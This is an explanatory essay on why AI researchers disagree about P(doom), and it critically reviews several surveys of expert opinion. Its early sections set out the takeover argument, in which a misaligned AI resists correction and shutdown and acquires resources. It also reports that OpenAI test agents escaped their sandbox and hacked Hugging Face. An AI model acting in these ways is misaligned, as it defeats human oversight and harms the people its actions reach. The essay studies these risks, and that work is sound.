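# Why AI researchers disagree about existential risk and P(doom)

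## What P(doom) means and how far apart the estimates are

P(doom) is a person's stated probability that artificial intelligence will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of humanity's prospects. AI researchers' estimates span nearly the whole range from 0 to 100 percent. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on the neural networks behind today's AI, put his below 0.01 percent in 2024. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, puts his above 99 percent. The median in one large 2023 survey of AI researchers was 5 percent.

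The programmer Tim Tyler seems to have first used the term in a May 2009 comment on LessWrong, a discussion site for people interested in reasoning and probability. Tyler was a skeptic writing about doom in general. He wondered why "p(doom) has apparently been so consistently overestimated", and suggested that people who predict the end of the world may be seeking attention. The term remained a half-joke among insiders until 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award with LeCun, began to warn the public about AI.

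P(doom) reached a much wider audience in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and wrote that people at these companies "earnestly believe" AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, publicly agreed that AI could kill all humans and put the probability at ">10% within the next decade" (Harford, 2026, *The problem with P(doom)*).

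### What the number leaves open

Unlike most estimates, Hubinger's specifies both an outcome (everyone dies) and a deadline (ten years). *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) reports that some people who give a P(doom) mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society. The mathematician Timothy Gowers counts only extinction in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026).

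The definition of doom can more than double one person's estimate. In April 2023 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano estimated about a 50 percent chance that humanity will have irreversibly messed up its future within ten years of building powerful AI, but only about a 20 percent chance of extinction. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, gave a range of 5 to 50 percent in October 2026 and said his answer depends on the definition of doom.

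People also differ over which causes to count. Scribner describes two broad routes to catastrophe, in which humans either turn very powerful AI into a weapon or lose control of it. Someone who counts only loss of control will leave out an engineered pandemic that terrorists start with an AI's help. Aaronson's range includes scenarios where humans doom themselves and AI merely plays a causal role.

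Some estimates also depend on a condition. In October 2026, Geoffrey Irving, who has worked on AI safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the British government's AI institute, gave a figure of 50 percent, assuming that someone builds superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. A person who doubts that anyone will build it soon could accept his estimate and still report a low P(doom) for the next decade.

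Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, has a standard way to make vague forecasts testable, which Harford summarizes as tying them to something measurable, setting a deadline and waiting. Waiting is not much use for extinction, because nobody would be left to check the forecast if it came true. Tetlock is now part of a project in which AI systems also forecast smaller AI disasters, starting from a thousand deaths. Those systems put the chance that AI kills roughly a billion people below 0.5 percent by 2030 and below 5 percent by 2050. Hubinger gives extinction by 2036 more than 10 percent, which commits him to at least that much for a billion deaths by 2050. Different definitions therefore can't explain the gap between his estimate and theirs.

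Even a well-specified estimate loses its details as people repeat it. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes Hubinger's "within the next decade" correctly but a few lines later changes it to "by 2030", which cuts ten years to about four. A report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近* (2026), credits Hubinger's estimate to Coxon. Forlini's headline applies LeCun's phrase "zero concerns" to human extinction, but in the article LeCun uses it about recent incidents with AI agents.

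### The basic argument and the basic doubts

The argument for existential risk starts from how developers make current AI. They train a system until it performs well, rather than writing its behavior line by line, and they cannot reliably tell from the result what it will pursue in situations unlike its training. Alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. Hubinger says that Anthropic has not solved alignment for superintelligent AI and is not close to doing so.

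Suppose a company builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches or exceeds humans across most cognitive work, and the system's goals are slightly wrong. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals. Whatever its goal, a system is more likely to achieve it if nobody switches it off and if it controls more money, computing power and infrastructure. A misaligned system would therefore have reason to resist correction even if it had no malice toward people. If it could also help build more capable successors, the gap between what AI can do and what people can supervise would widen. Humanity might then lose a contest with a far more capable opponent and have no chance to try again.

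A skeptic can break this chain at several places, and LeCun attacks most of them. He denies that machines will want to preserve themselves unless someone builds that desire in. At a press event in Seoul in October 2026, which 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, covered, LeCun said that outside mathematics and software today's AI mostly reproduces knowledge humans have already accumulated. He also argued that AI advances gradually in many separate areas, so no system will suddenly appear with the power to dominate humanity, and that with proper safety standards developing AI is safer than building jet aircraft. Others make Tyler's point from 2009: people have predicted the end of the world many times and have always been wrong. (The obvious reply is that nobody would be around to record the exception.)

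The two sides can draw opposite lessons from the same event. In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their sandbox, the sealed-off software environment meant to contain them, and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. LeCun told Forlini that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that the sandboxes were badly designed. Hinton sees the event as a warning come true. In a Guardian interview described in *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026), he said that a few years ago people dismissed rogue agents that talk to each other as science fiction, and now "it's all happened".

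### The spread of estimates

The table lists some of the best-known estimates from people who build or study AI, with the date of each and, where the speaker named one, the outcome it refers to.

| Person | P(doom) | Date | Outcome, period or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs | below 0.01% | April 2024 | "Less likely than an asteroid wiping us out" |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | above 10% | September 2026 | All humans die within ten years |
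| Geoffrey Hinton, University of Toronto | 10–20% | August 2026 | AI wipes out humanity in the coming decades |
| Yoshua Bengio, University of Montreal | about 20% | July 2023 | "It turns out catastrophic" |
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | 25% | September 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" |
| Paul Christiano, alignment researcher | about 50% | April 2023 | Future irreversibly damaged within ten years of powerful AI |
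| Geoffrey Irving, AI safety researcher | 50% | October 2026 | If someone builds superintelligence |
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99.99% | In circulation in September 2026 | Within a hundred years |

Several of these estimates are old, and the people who gave them have since described their views mostly in words rather than numbers. LeCun has not softened his view. Scribner quotes him calling any estimate a wild guess, but doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", and in October 2026 he told Forlini that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

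In 2023, Bengio explained how he had reached his estimate of about 20 percent. He gave AI a 50 percent chance of reaching human-level ability within a decade, and a somewhat better than even chance that the AI itself, or people using it, would then act against humanity at scale. Multiplying the two gives a little over 25 percent, which he lowered to about 20 after further considerations. He has sounded more alarmed since, and it is hard to guess whether he would still say 20 percent. In September 2026 he said that humanity is "losing control" of the technology, in RTL Today's *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (2026), and he repeated the warning that November in CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*.

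In June 2024, Hinton gave two estimates. His own independent impression was above 50 percent, but he lowered it to 10 to 20 percent after allowing for the opinions of others. Journalists quote the lower figure. If other researchers make a similar adjustment without saying so, their private impressions lie further apart than the published numbers. Hinton does not claim much precision. He told CNN in August 2026 that people who offer such probabilities are "just giving you their gut feeling", and told the BBC a month later that 10 percent seemed not unreasonable, though it would be silly to say 1 percent. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, objects that Hinton's figure is "not grounded on science", as Constantin reports. Hinton partly agrees, saying that he is pointing to a serious risk and not predicting anything specific.

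### How likely, how soon, and what to do

Two people who compare their P(doom) may be disagreeing about how likely catastrophe is once powerful AI exists, about how soon powerful AI will arrive, or about what anyone should do. Likelihood and timing combine in any estimate that has a deadline. Leaving aside catastrophes that weaker AI might cause, the relation for a given year T is:

P(catastrophe by T) = P(powerful AI by T) × P(catastrophe by T, given powerful AI by T)

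Two researchers can report the same P(doom) while disagreeing about both when superintelligence will arrive and how dangerous it would be. One might see a 20 percent chance of superintelligence by 2036 and a 50 percent chance that it then ends in disaster by that year. Another might be certain that superintelligence will arrive by 2036 but put the chance of disaster by then at 10 percent. Both would report a P(doom) of 10 percent for 2036. Researchers can also differ on P(doom) without disagreeing about how dangerous AGI would be. In 2023, some dismissed existential risk as science fiction because they were confident that AGI was a long way off, but that is a view about timing and leaves open how dangerous AGI would be once it arrived.

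Hinton's timeline has shortened, but his probability estimate has stayed between 10 and 20 percent since at least 2024. According to 凤凰网, he told the BBC that he used to place a possible catastrophe 30 to 50 years away, then 10 to 20, and now perhaps ten years or less. His probability may have stayed the same partly because "the coming decades" is vague enough to cover all of those dates.

An estimate of P(doom) does not settle what to do about it. Hinton considers 10 percent high enough to act on, since nobody would board a bus with a 10 percent chance of crashing. Gowers says he does not know how worried to be, but he joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety. He reasons that lowering the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save more than eight million lives in expectation. Huang rejects Hinton's figure but still says that a lab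 that lacks control of its AI should not ship it. Coxon and Hubinger both think AI could kill everyone, but Coxon resigned from Anthropic while Hubinger still works there. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the psychologist Gary Marcus (2026) accepts that AI brings many real risks but complains that constant talk of extinction has made matters worse.

### Why the cause of the disagreement matters

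If researchers dismiss the risk because they have never met the arguments for it, teaching them the arguments should narrow the gap between estimates. If the gap comes from loosely worded questions, better questions should narrow it, and people may turn out to disagree less than they seem to. But if the estimates come from deep assumptions about what AI is, or from loyalty to a group, teaching and careful wording may not change much. An outsider could reasonably give more weight to the better-informed side if the disagreement comes from ignorance. If it comes from group loyalty, the number of people on each side is poor evidence of who is right.

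People who have studied the dispute or taken part in it offer six main explanations:

- **Unequal familiarity.** Many researchers are unconcerned largely because they do not know the AI safety literature. This is the familiarity explanation.
- **Different concepts.** Some people hold a tool view, in which advanced AI is controllable software without goals of its own. Others hold an agent view, in which it acts on its own goals and may resist control. They also differ over what counts as existential.
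- **Survey methods.** Answers can shift with the way a question is put (a framing effect), and the people who answer a survey may differ in opinion from those who do not (non-response bias).
- **Ways of reasoning.** People use different methods to put a probability on an event with no precedent.
- **Professional communities.** Fields and employers attract people with certain views, then reward or reinforce those views.
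- **Public camps.** The debate has sorted people into sides with names such as "doomer", for those who expect catastrophe, and "accelerationist", for those who want AI developed as fast as possible.

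## The familiarity explanation: a survey of 111 AI experts

Roman Yampolskiy, who has the highest P(doom) in the previous section's table, argued in *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) that many of his less worried colleagues are the "wrong experts". Most AI researchers specialize in one branch of the field, such as computer vision, and he sees no reason why that should make them experts on safety. He compared them to someone who knows everything about cement but not where a building's emergency exits should go. He wrote that many commentators seem completely unaware of the main books and arguments, while others have rejected the arguments after meeting only weak versions of them. He also listed other causes, including researchers' financial interest in building AI, but the only remedy he saw was education, because a "sharp mind" that studied the best of the literature would find it difficult to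 remain unconvinced. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in a catalog of skeptics' arguments with the same main title, wrote that "the lack of urgency simply lies in a lack of education".

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts and concluded that skepticism "may stem more from unfamiliarity" with the alignment literature than from disagreement with its premises. Experts in his survey who knew the literature did tend to worry more, but the connection is weaker than his summary suggests, and a handful of respondents may account for much of it.

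### Whom Field asked, and what

Field emailed the survey to 1,090 people, and about 10 percent answered. Most of those he emailed had published papers at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. He added around 100 doctoral students, roughly 20 LinkedIn contacts, and the AI safety researchers in the Cambridge ERA:AI fellowship, which also funded his work. Participants needed a year of postgraduate experience in a machine learning role or one peer-reviewed paper. "Expert" therefore includes people early in their careers; the academics had a median of about five years' experience.

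Respondents first rated how well they knew eight concepts, on a five-step scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well". Four came from machine learning:

- machine learning algorithms in general
- logistic regression, a basic method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes
- empirical risk minimization, which means choosing the model with the smallest average error on the training data
- Markov random fields, which represent the dependencies among many variables as a graph

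The other four came from AI safety:

- the AI alignment problem
- scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI systems on work that people cannot easily check themselves
- instrumental convergence
- coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser, better informed and had longer to reflect

Field picked both lists to run from the widely known to the highly specialized.

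| Concept | Never heard of it, or only heard of it | Know it well or a fair amount |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning algorithms | 0% | not reported |
| Logistic regression | 2% | not reported |
| Markov random fields | 41% | not reported |
| Empirical risk minimization | 43% | not reported |
| AI alignment problem | 33% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | 58% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 21% |
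| Coherent extrapolated volition | 77% | 8% |

Respondents then rated nine statements about AI from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The statements came from interviews that the researcher Vael Gates held with around 100 AI experts in 2022, presenting standard arguments for existential risk and asking for reactions. Field transcribed 42 of those interviews, used the language model Claude to extract the main objections and counterarguments, and rewrote the top nine as statements someone could accept or reject. He sorted them using Yampolskiy's taxonomy of objections. Some concern priorities (whether the risk is worth worrying about now), some are technical (whether it could happen), and two fit neither group.

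| Statement, shortened | Agree | Safety researchers' mean | Academics' mean | Industry mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs may have a welfare that matters morally | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing machine learning paradigms can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
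| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AI | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

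Field defined AGI for respondents as AI better at STEM research than the best human scientists. This demanding standard probably made AGI seem further away than a looser one would have. The answers are also at least two years old, and Field warns that breakthroughs can change expert opinion quickly.

Field treats the 77 percent who say researchers should be concerned as a consensus, but 43 percent of respondents say the risks are generally overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of them agreed with both statements. The two are compatible, since someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 percent could think it deserves attention and still think that Yampolskiy exaggerates.

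### Two clusters of beliefs

Field then drew a network with a line between any two beliefs that correlated at 0.25 or more. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that knowing one answer doesn't help you guess the other.) People who expected future AIs to be tools without goals also tended to say that the risks are overstated and that we can always switch off a misbehaving system. Field calls this tool view "AI as a controllable tool". In the agent view, which he calls "AI as an uncontrollable agent", people tended to expect AIs to have self-preservation drives and to believe that researchers should be concerned.

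The clusters also matched whether and when respondents wanted to build AGI. Those who wanted to build it soon rated the off-switch statement 3.4 on average, compared with 1.8 for those who never wanted to build it. Field found that people with the tool view were less familiar with alignment research.

Field's network is good evidence that these beliefs are correlated, but it can't show that experts "cluster into two viewpoints", as he writes, because it connects statements and doesn't sort people into groups. The same statements would still correlate if opinion ran smoothly from unworried to very worried, with most researchers somewhere in the middle.

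### What familiarity predicted

The main result for the familiarity explanation is a correlation of −0.23 between familiarity with instrumental convergence and agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated. People who were more familiar with the idea tended to agree less that the risks were overstated. The correlation for familiarity with scalable oversight was similar, at −0.21.

The differences look larger as percentages. Among people who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15 percent agreed that we can always just turn AI off, compared with 41 percent of everyone else. Among those familiar with instrumental convergence, 29 percent expected future AIs to be mere tools, compared with 41 percent of the rest.

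Squaring the correlation of −0.23 shows that familiarity with instrumental convergence accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in opinion on this statement. That is hard to reconcile with Field's conclusion that unfamiliarity "strongly correlated" with lower concern. The estimate is also imprecise, since with 111 respondents the data are compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.04 to −0.40. But a single question with five possible answers is a crude measure of what someone knows or believes, and crude measurement makes correlations look smaller than they are.

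A bigger problem for Field's explanation is that familiarity barely correlates with agreement that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, the survey's most direct measure of concern. The correlations are 0.09 for familiarity with instrumental convergence, 0.06 for scalable oversight and −0.06 for the alignment problem. Field wrote in the abstract that the least concerned participants were the least familiar with concepts like instrumental convergence. That is weakly true if concern means rejecting the claim that the risks are overstated, but the survey shows almost no such relationship if concern means thinking researchers should worry.

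(His chart of these results also has an error. It marks correlations as small as −0.10 as statistically significant at the 5 percent level, but with 111 people a correlation has to reach about 0.19 to pass that test. The −0.23 does pass.)

### Knowing the name and knowing the idea

Field measured whether people recognized terms, which may not show whether they knew the arguments. In the machine learning half of his list, about 43 percent of respondents had never heard of empirical risk minimization or had only heard of it. The term means minimizing a model's average error on its training data, which is most of what machine learning consists of. Many of these respondents presumably do this for a living without being familiar with the term.

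Something similar seems true of instrumental convergence. Although 63 percent had little or no familiarity with the term, 51 percent agreed that sufficiently advanced AI will spontaneously develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is close to what the term means. Field counted this as a point of consensus. The agreement also suggests that many researchers unfamiliar with the term had already met the idea or worked it out for themselves.

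Coherent extrapolated volition, a 2004 proposal about what an AI should aim for, is an odder test of familiarity with the arguments for existential risk. A person could know every major argument without having come across it. Knowing the phrase mostly shows that someone has spent time among people who talk about AI safety.

### Misquotations and corrections

Field wrote in his abstract that only 21 percent of the experts "had heard of" instrumental convergence, but his detailed results show that 21 percent is the share who know it well or a fair amount. Another 16 percent know it a little, and some of the remaining 63 percent chose "heard of it", so more than 37 percent had heard of it. It is therefore also wrong to say that 63 percent had never heard of it. Field made the same mistake with coherent extrapolated volition, which 8 percent know well or fairly well.

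The title is more misleading, because Field did not ask anyone for a P(doom) and so has no direct evidence on why estimates differ. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) nevertheless cites him as showing that experts' disagreement on P(doom) follows partly from their exposure to safety ideas, and it links the tool view to a low P(doom) and the agent view to a high one. Those links are a sensible guess about what his respondents would have answered. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites him for the range of scenarios that "doom" covers, which his paper does not go into.

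At least one survey before Field's had measured familiarity with AI safety, although Field wrote that earlier surveys had not. In the survey behind *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), 3 percent of machine learning researchers called themselves "not familiar at all" with AI safety and 15 percent "very familiar", and the average was moderate. Together with Field's numbers, these results suggest that most researchers know roughly what AI safety is but far fewer know its technical vocabulary.

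### How much depends on a few safety researchers

Field reports that 9.3 percent of his respondents were AI safety researchers, and one of his charts lists 10 of them, but the true number was probably smaller. His four career percentages (66.3, 16.3, 9.3 and 8.1) all correspond to whole numbers of people if 86 respondents answered that question, and 9.3 percent of 86 is 8. The average ratings suggest that only seven safety researchers rated the statements, since all nine of their averages are multiples of one seventh to two decimal places (for example, 1.57 is 11/7 and 4.71 is 33/7). Field does not give the count, so this is an inference from his published figures.

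Seven or eight people can matter a great deal in a sample this small if their answers are extreme, and these were. They gave "catastrophic risks are overstated" an average of 1.57. For the overall average to come out at 3.13, everyone else must have averaged about 3.29. The gap of 1.72 points is about 1.45 standard deviations. (A standard deviation is a measure of how widely answers spread around their average, and for this statement it was 1.19.)

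Now suppose that familiarity had no connection with opinion among the safety researchers, and none among everyone else. The whole sample would still show a correlation if safety researchers both knew more and worried more. Its size would be:

correlation = (share in the group) × (share outside it) × (gap in opinion) × (gap in familiarity)

with both gaps in standard deviations. Putting in the known numbers gives:

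−0.23 ≈ 0.093 × 0.907 × (−1.45) × 1.9

If safety researchers scored about 1.9 standard deviations higher than everyone else on familiarity with instrumental convergence, that difference alone would produce Field's main result. Judging from the percentages he reports, this would be around 2.5 steps on his five-step scale. On average, safety researchers would fall between knowing the concept a fair amount and knowing it well, while everyone else would have only heard of it. That gap is large but not outlandish, since most of the safety researchers came from a fellowship devoted to the subject. A gap half as large would produce about half the correlation.

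None of this proves that the connection disappears among ordinary machine learning researchers. Field does not report recalculating the correlation without the safety researchers, which would test this directly.

The contrast between 15 and 41 percent on turning AI off has the same weakness. The 23 percent of respondents who knew scalable oversight were 20 to 26 people, depending on how many answered, so 15 percent of them is three or four people. If there were seven safety researchers, their average of 1.29 on this statement is too low for any of them to have agreed. If all seven also knew the concept, then a little over a fifth of the other 13 to 19 people who knew it agreed. That is still well below 41 percent and may be a real difference, but chance could easily produce it in a group that small.

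### Which way the influence runs

Field favors the interpretation that knowledge leads to concern. On this account, researchers who have never thought about instrumental convergence picture a dangerous AI as a vengeful movie robot and dismiss the risk. They take it more seriously once they see why a system with an ordinary goal might resist being switched off. Field suggests that public discussion presents "cartoonish" versions of safety concerns, while the technical literature gets much less attention. This explanation is plausible and probably true of some people.

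Concern about advanced AI could equally lead people to read about its risks. Few people spend years studying a danger they consider imaginary, so any group that knows the literature well will include many people who were worried before they read it. The same problem affects Yampolskiy's argument about the wrong experts. He is right that training in computer vision does not teach anyone about alignment. But if worried people are more likely to become safety experts, those experts' agreement that the risk is serious is weaker evidence than it looks.

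Joining the safety field could also produce both the knowledge and the concern. A fellowship in AI safety attracts applicants who take the risk seriously, then surrounds them with colleagues who use terms like "scalable oversight" every day. The alignment problem is the central idea in the argument for existential risk, yet in Field's data familiarity with it correlates at only −0.10 with thinking the risks overstated. The correlations are about twice as large for the two more specialized terms. This fits rather well with an effect of joining the field, since insiders are more likely to know those terms. Field's side could reasonably reply that many people will claim to know about "alignment" after reading a few headlines, so the rarer terms may better identify those who have read the literature.

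Unspoken assumptions, as well as a lack of knowledge, may keep researchers calm. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML*, an essay on a forum for effective altruists, notes that good ideas and conversations about AGI have spread through machine learning "weirdly slowly", but treats the field's inaction as a separate puzzle. Its author thinks the inaction comes less from confident beliefs that AGI will go well, or is far off, than from an assumption that things go well by default and nothing needs to change until there is overwhelming evidence to the contrary, which a researcher could still hold after learning every term on Field's list.

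### The reading experiment

A survey at a single moment can't separate these possibilities, but an experiment can, and Field included one. After the first round of ratings, software assigned each person at random to read a short passage, which took less than five minutes, and then to rate the statements again. There were four texts:

- an excerpt from *Myths and Moonshine* by Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, which summarizes the worry about alignment
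- Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, a well-known warning that deals mostly with other technologies
- part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a vivid scenario set in the near future
- a WIRED news article on blocking malicious uses of AI, which mentions neither AGI nor existential risk and served as the baseline

Respondents found Russell's excerpt the most convincing. After reading, people moved slightly toward concern, but none of the texts had a statistically significant effect.

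This result is disappointing for anyone who hopes to narrow the dispute by teaching, but it is not strong evidence that they are wrong. Only 87 people got past the readings, so each text had about 22 readers. A comparison between two groups of that size will reliably detect a difference of about one point on the five-point scale, but could easily miss a much smaller one. Asking the same people before and after the reading makes somewhat smaller differences detectable, but hardly anyone would expect five minutes of reading to move a professional's opinion by a full point. Reading Russell's excerpt also doesn't give someone knowledge of a body of research, which is what skeptics lack according to the familiarity explanation.

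Field took the lack of movement as a sign that the two worldviews are robust, and suggested that people may be defensive or find it hard to update their beliefs. This is hard to reconcile with his other conclusion, because if skeptics mainly lack information, giving them some should help. If their worldview is robust enough to withstand the arguments, unfamiliarity is not the main reason they are skeptical.

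Some written comments came from respondents who clearly understood the argument and thought it was wrong. One complained of a passage that "they extrapolate naively from a graph", and pointed out that extending Moore's law far enough would require transistors smaller than physics allows. Another wrote that current language models "are non-agential and have no intrinsic motivations or objectives". Field chose which comments to print, so they don't show how common such objections are. But reading more about instrumental convergence would probably not answer these objections, because the respondents doubt that the trends will continue or that the systems will have goals.

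### Who counts as an expert

Field quotes Yampolskiy's point about expertise at length and thinks the survey data support it, since the average respondent knew machine learning much better than AI safety. He is right about that gap. Among the academics, 70 percent had at most heard of instrumental convergence, while all of them had some working knowledge of logistic regression.

A skeptic could use the same reasoning to argue that worry about AGI reflects ignorance of machine learning. The most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with machine learning concepts, and familiarity with Markov random fields correlated at 0.28 with the belief that AGI is too far away to worry about, a little stronger than Field's headline result. Some skeptics do argue this, and Yampolskiy has met the objection that safety researchers who don't write code are unqualified to judge the risk. He replies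 that nobody needs to work in a wet lab to understand the danger of a pandemic from biological weapons. That seems fair, but a skeptic can similarly reply that nobody needs to know the phrase "coherent extrapolated volition" to have a reasonable opinion about whether people will be able to switch off their software.

Field acknowledges many of the survey's weaknesses, including the small sample, the short list of objections and the lack of any follow-up to see whether changes of opinion lasted. He describes the response rate as an estimate. He also warns that people already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to respond than skeptics. He split respondents by career to reduce this bias, but the correlations pool all respondents, so the split doesn't help there.

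In an essay on resilience in the age of AI, Field (2026) wrote that he is "quite concerned" about several dangers from AI, including loss of control, though he criticized overconfident predictions from both LeCun and Amodei. He is now a doctoral student in a cybersecurity lab at the University of Louisville that Yampolskiy founded and directs, according to the World Economic Forum's profile *Roman V. Yampolskiy*. His views and this connection may help explain why he first interpreted the survey's numbers as a result of unfamiliarity, but they are no reason to distrust the numbers themselves.

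Field's next study, *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), gave more weight to other causes. It drew on interviews with 25 researchers about AI that speeds up its own development. The team found seven of them through papers that built tools for AI-assisted research or that defended or attacked the idea of an intelligence explosion, so those seven already knew the subject. The interviewees still disagreed, with academics more skeptical than staff at the leading companies, and Field and colleagues attributed this largely to institutional culture and incentives. One doctoral student, however, pointed to unfamiliarity, saying, "I don't even think the majority of AI researchers even think about this problem."

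## Whether knowing the arguments goes with more concern

In a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, AI researchers who had barely thought about existential risk from AI gave it a median probability of 5 percent, the same as researchers overall. If researchers were calm because they never think about the problem, those who had thought about it least should have given the lowest estimates.

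### Thinking more and worrying more

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues and asked how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. The lowest answer, "very little", came with the example "I can't remember thinking about this." The next, "a little", meant that the topic had come up in conversation a few times. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey, people who chose either of these answers gave a median probability of 5 percent for human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, the same as the whole sample. The median was 9 percent among people who had thought about it "a lot" or "a great deal".

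That difference is in the direction the familiarity explanation predicts, but it is small compared with the disagreement among researchers. The middle half of answers spanned 19 percentage points on one version of the extinction question, which about half the respondents saw.

In another question, people divided 100 percent among five long-run outcomes of human-level AI, from extremely good to extremely bad. The two groups gave the same median for extremely bad outcomes, again 5 percent. The people who had thought more gave a higher median for extremely good outcomes, 15 percent compared with 10, so they were slightly more hopeful on this question even though they were slightly more fearful on the extinction question.

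The survey's appendix also reports a much larger difference, which is probably a mistake. In one table, 71 percent of those who had thought more gave extremely bad outcomes a probability above 10 percent, compared with 34 percent of those who had thought less. But the median answer among those who had thought more was 5 percent, which is impossible if 71 percent of them answered above 10. The same table has 41 percent of them giving extremely good outcomes a probability above 10 percent, which is also inconsistent with their median of 15. If the 71 and the 41 were swapped, and "above 10" means "10 or above", the numbers fit both medians, as well as the 38 percent of all respondents who gave extremely bad outcomes at least 10 percent. The correct figures for extremely bad outcomes would then be 41 percent and 34 percent. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) repeated the table in the journal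 version, with a caption saying that people who had thought more were "substantially more likely" to expect the worst.

A defender of the familiarity explanation could rightly object that thinking about superhuman machines is not the same as reading the alignment literature. Someone who can't remember thinking about a subject presumably makes up a probability on the spot, so an answer of 5 percent from such a person may not mean much. Grace and colleagues also point out that the concern may have come before the thinking, and Field's survey has the same problem.

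Another question in the survey avoids some of this difficulty because it supplied the argument. Some respondents read a summary of Stuart Russell's case that a very capable AI will do exactly what people tell it to, even when they meant something else. Just over half of them called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57 percent thought it harder than other problems in AI. But they did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems. Many researchers seem able to accept the argument when they see it and still not think the problem urgent.

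### An hour with a persuasive speaker

Five minutes of reading had no detectable effect on the experts in Field's experiment, but a longer and more forceful presentation changed the views of an audience at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes. He wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about AI alignment. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned Soares for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as the possibility that language models understand human values better because they learn from human writing. The audience then asked questions for another 13 minutes.

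Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, compared the survey answers of 89 people before and after the event. The main question used AI Impacts' wording on extinction and disempowerment, but added the assumption that companies develop AI largely unimpeded. Respondents chose one of seven probability ranges, and the average estimate, calculated from the midpoints, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Most people did not change their answer, but 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it.

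| How much they had heard before | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The remaining person had heard nothing. Newcomers moved most, as you would expect if the arguments are persuasive and new to them. Two experts (20 percent) moved down, which is too few to show a trend.

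The participants' starting estimates are harder to reconcile with the familiarity explanation. If hearing the arguments makes people worry, those who had heard a lot should have arrived with higher estimates than those who had heard a little. Kestin and Soares found no significant relationship between earlier exposure and starting estimates. By the end of the evening the relationship was significant, and people with more earlier exposure tended to give lower final estimates (a correlation of −0.25).

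One possible reason is that the newcomers had heard mostly one side, while people who had followed the debate knew the replies. Another is that people who know little about AI risk but attend a talk called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* are probably more worried than most people who know little about it. That would hide any relationship between exposure and concern that exists outside the audience. The audience was unusual, since its median estimate before the talk was around 50 percent, ten times the median among AI researchers.

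Soares was also testing the effect of his own talk, with no comparison group. People answered immediately afterward, when some may have felt pressure to agree with him, though the survey's anonymity should have reduced that pressure. Kestin and Soares asked about earlier exposure only after the event, when an hour of discussion may have changed how much people thought they had known. Only 8 of the 89 were faculty or academic researchers in any field. The study is decent evidence that an hour of argument can move interested newcomers, at least briefly, but weak evidence about AI researchers.

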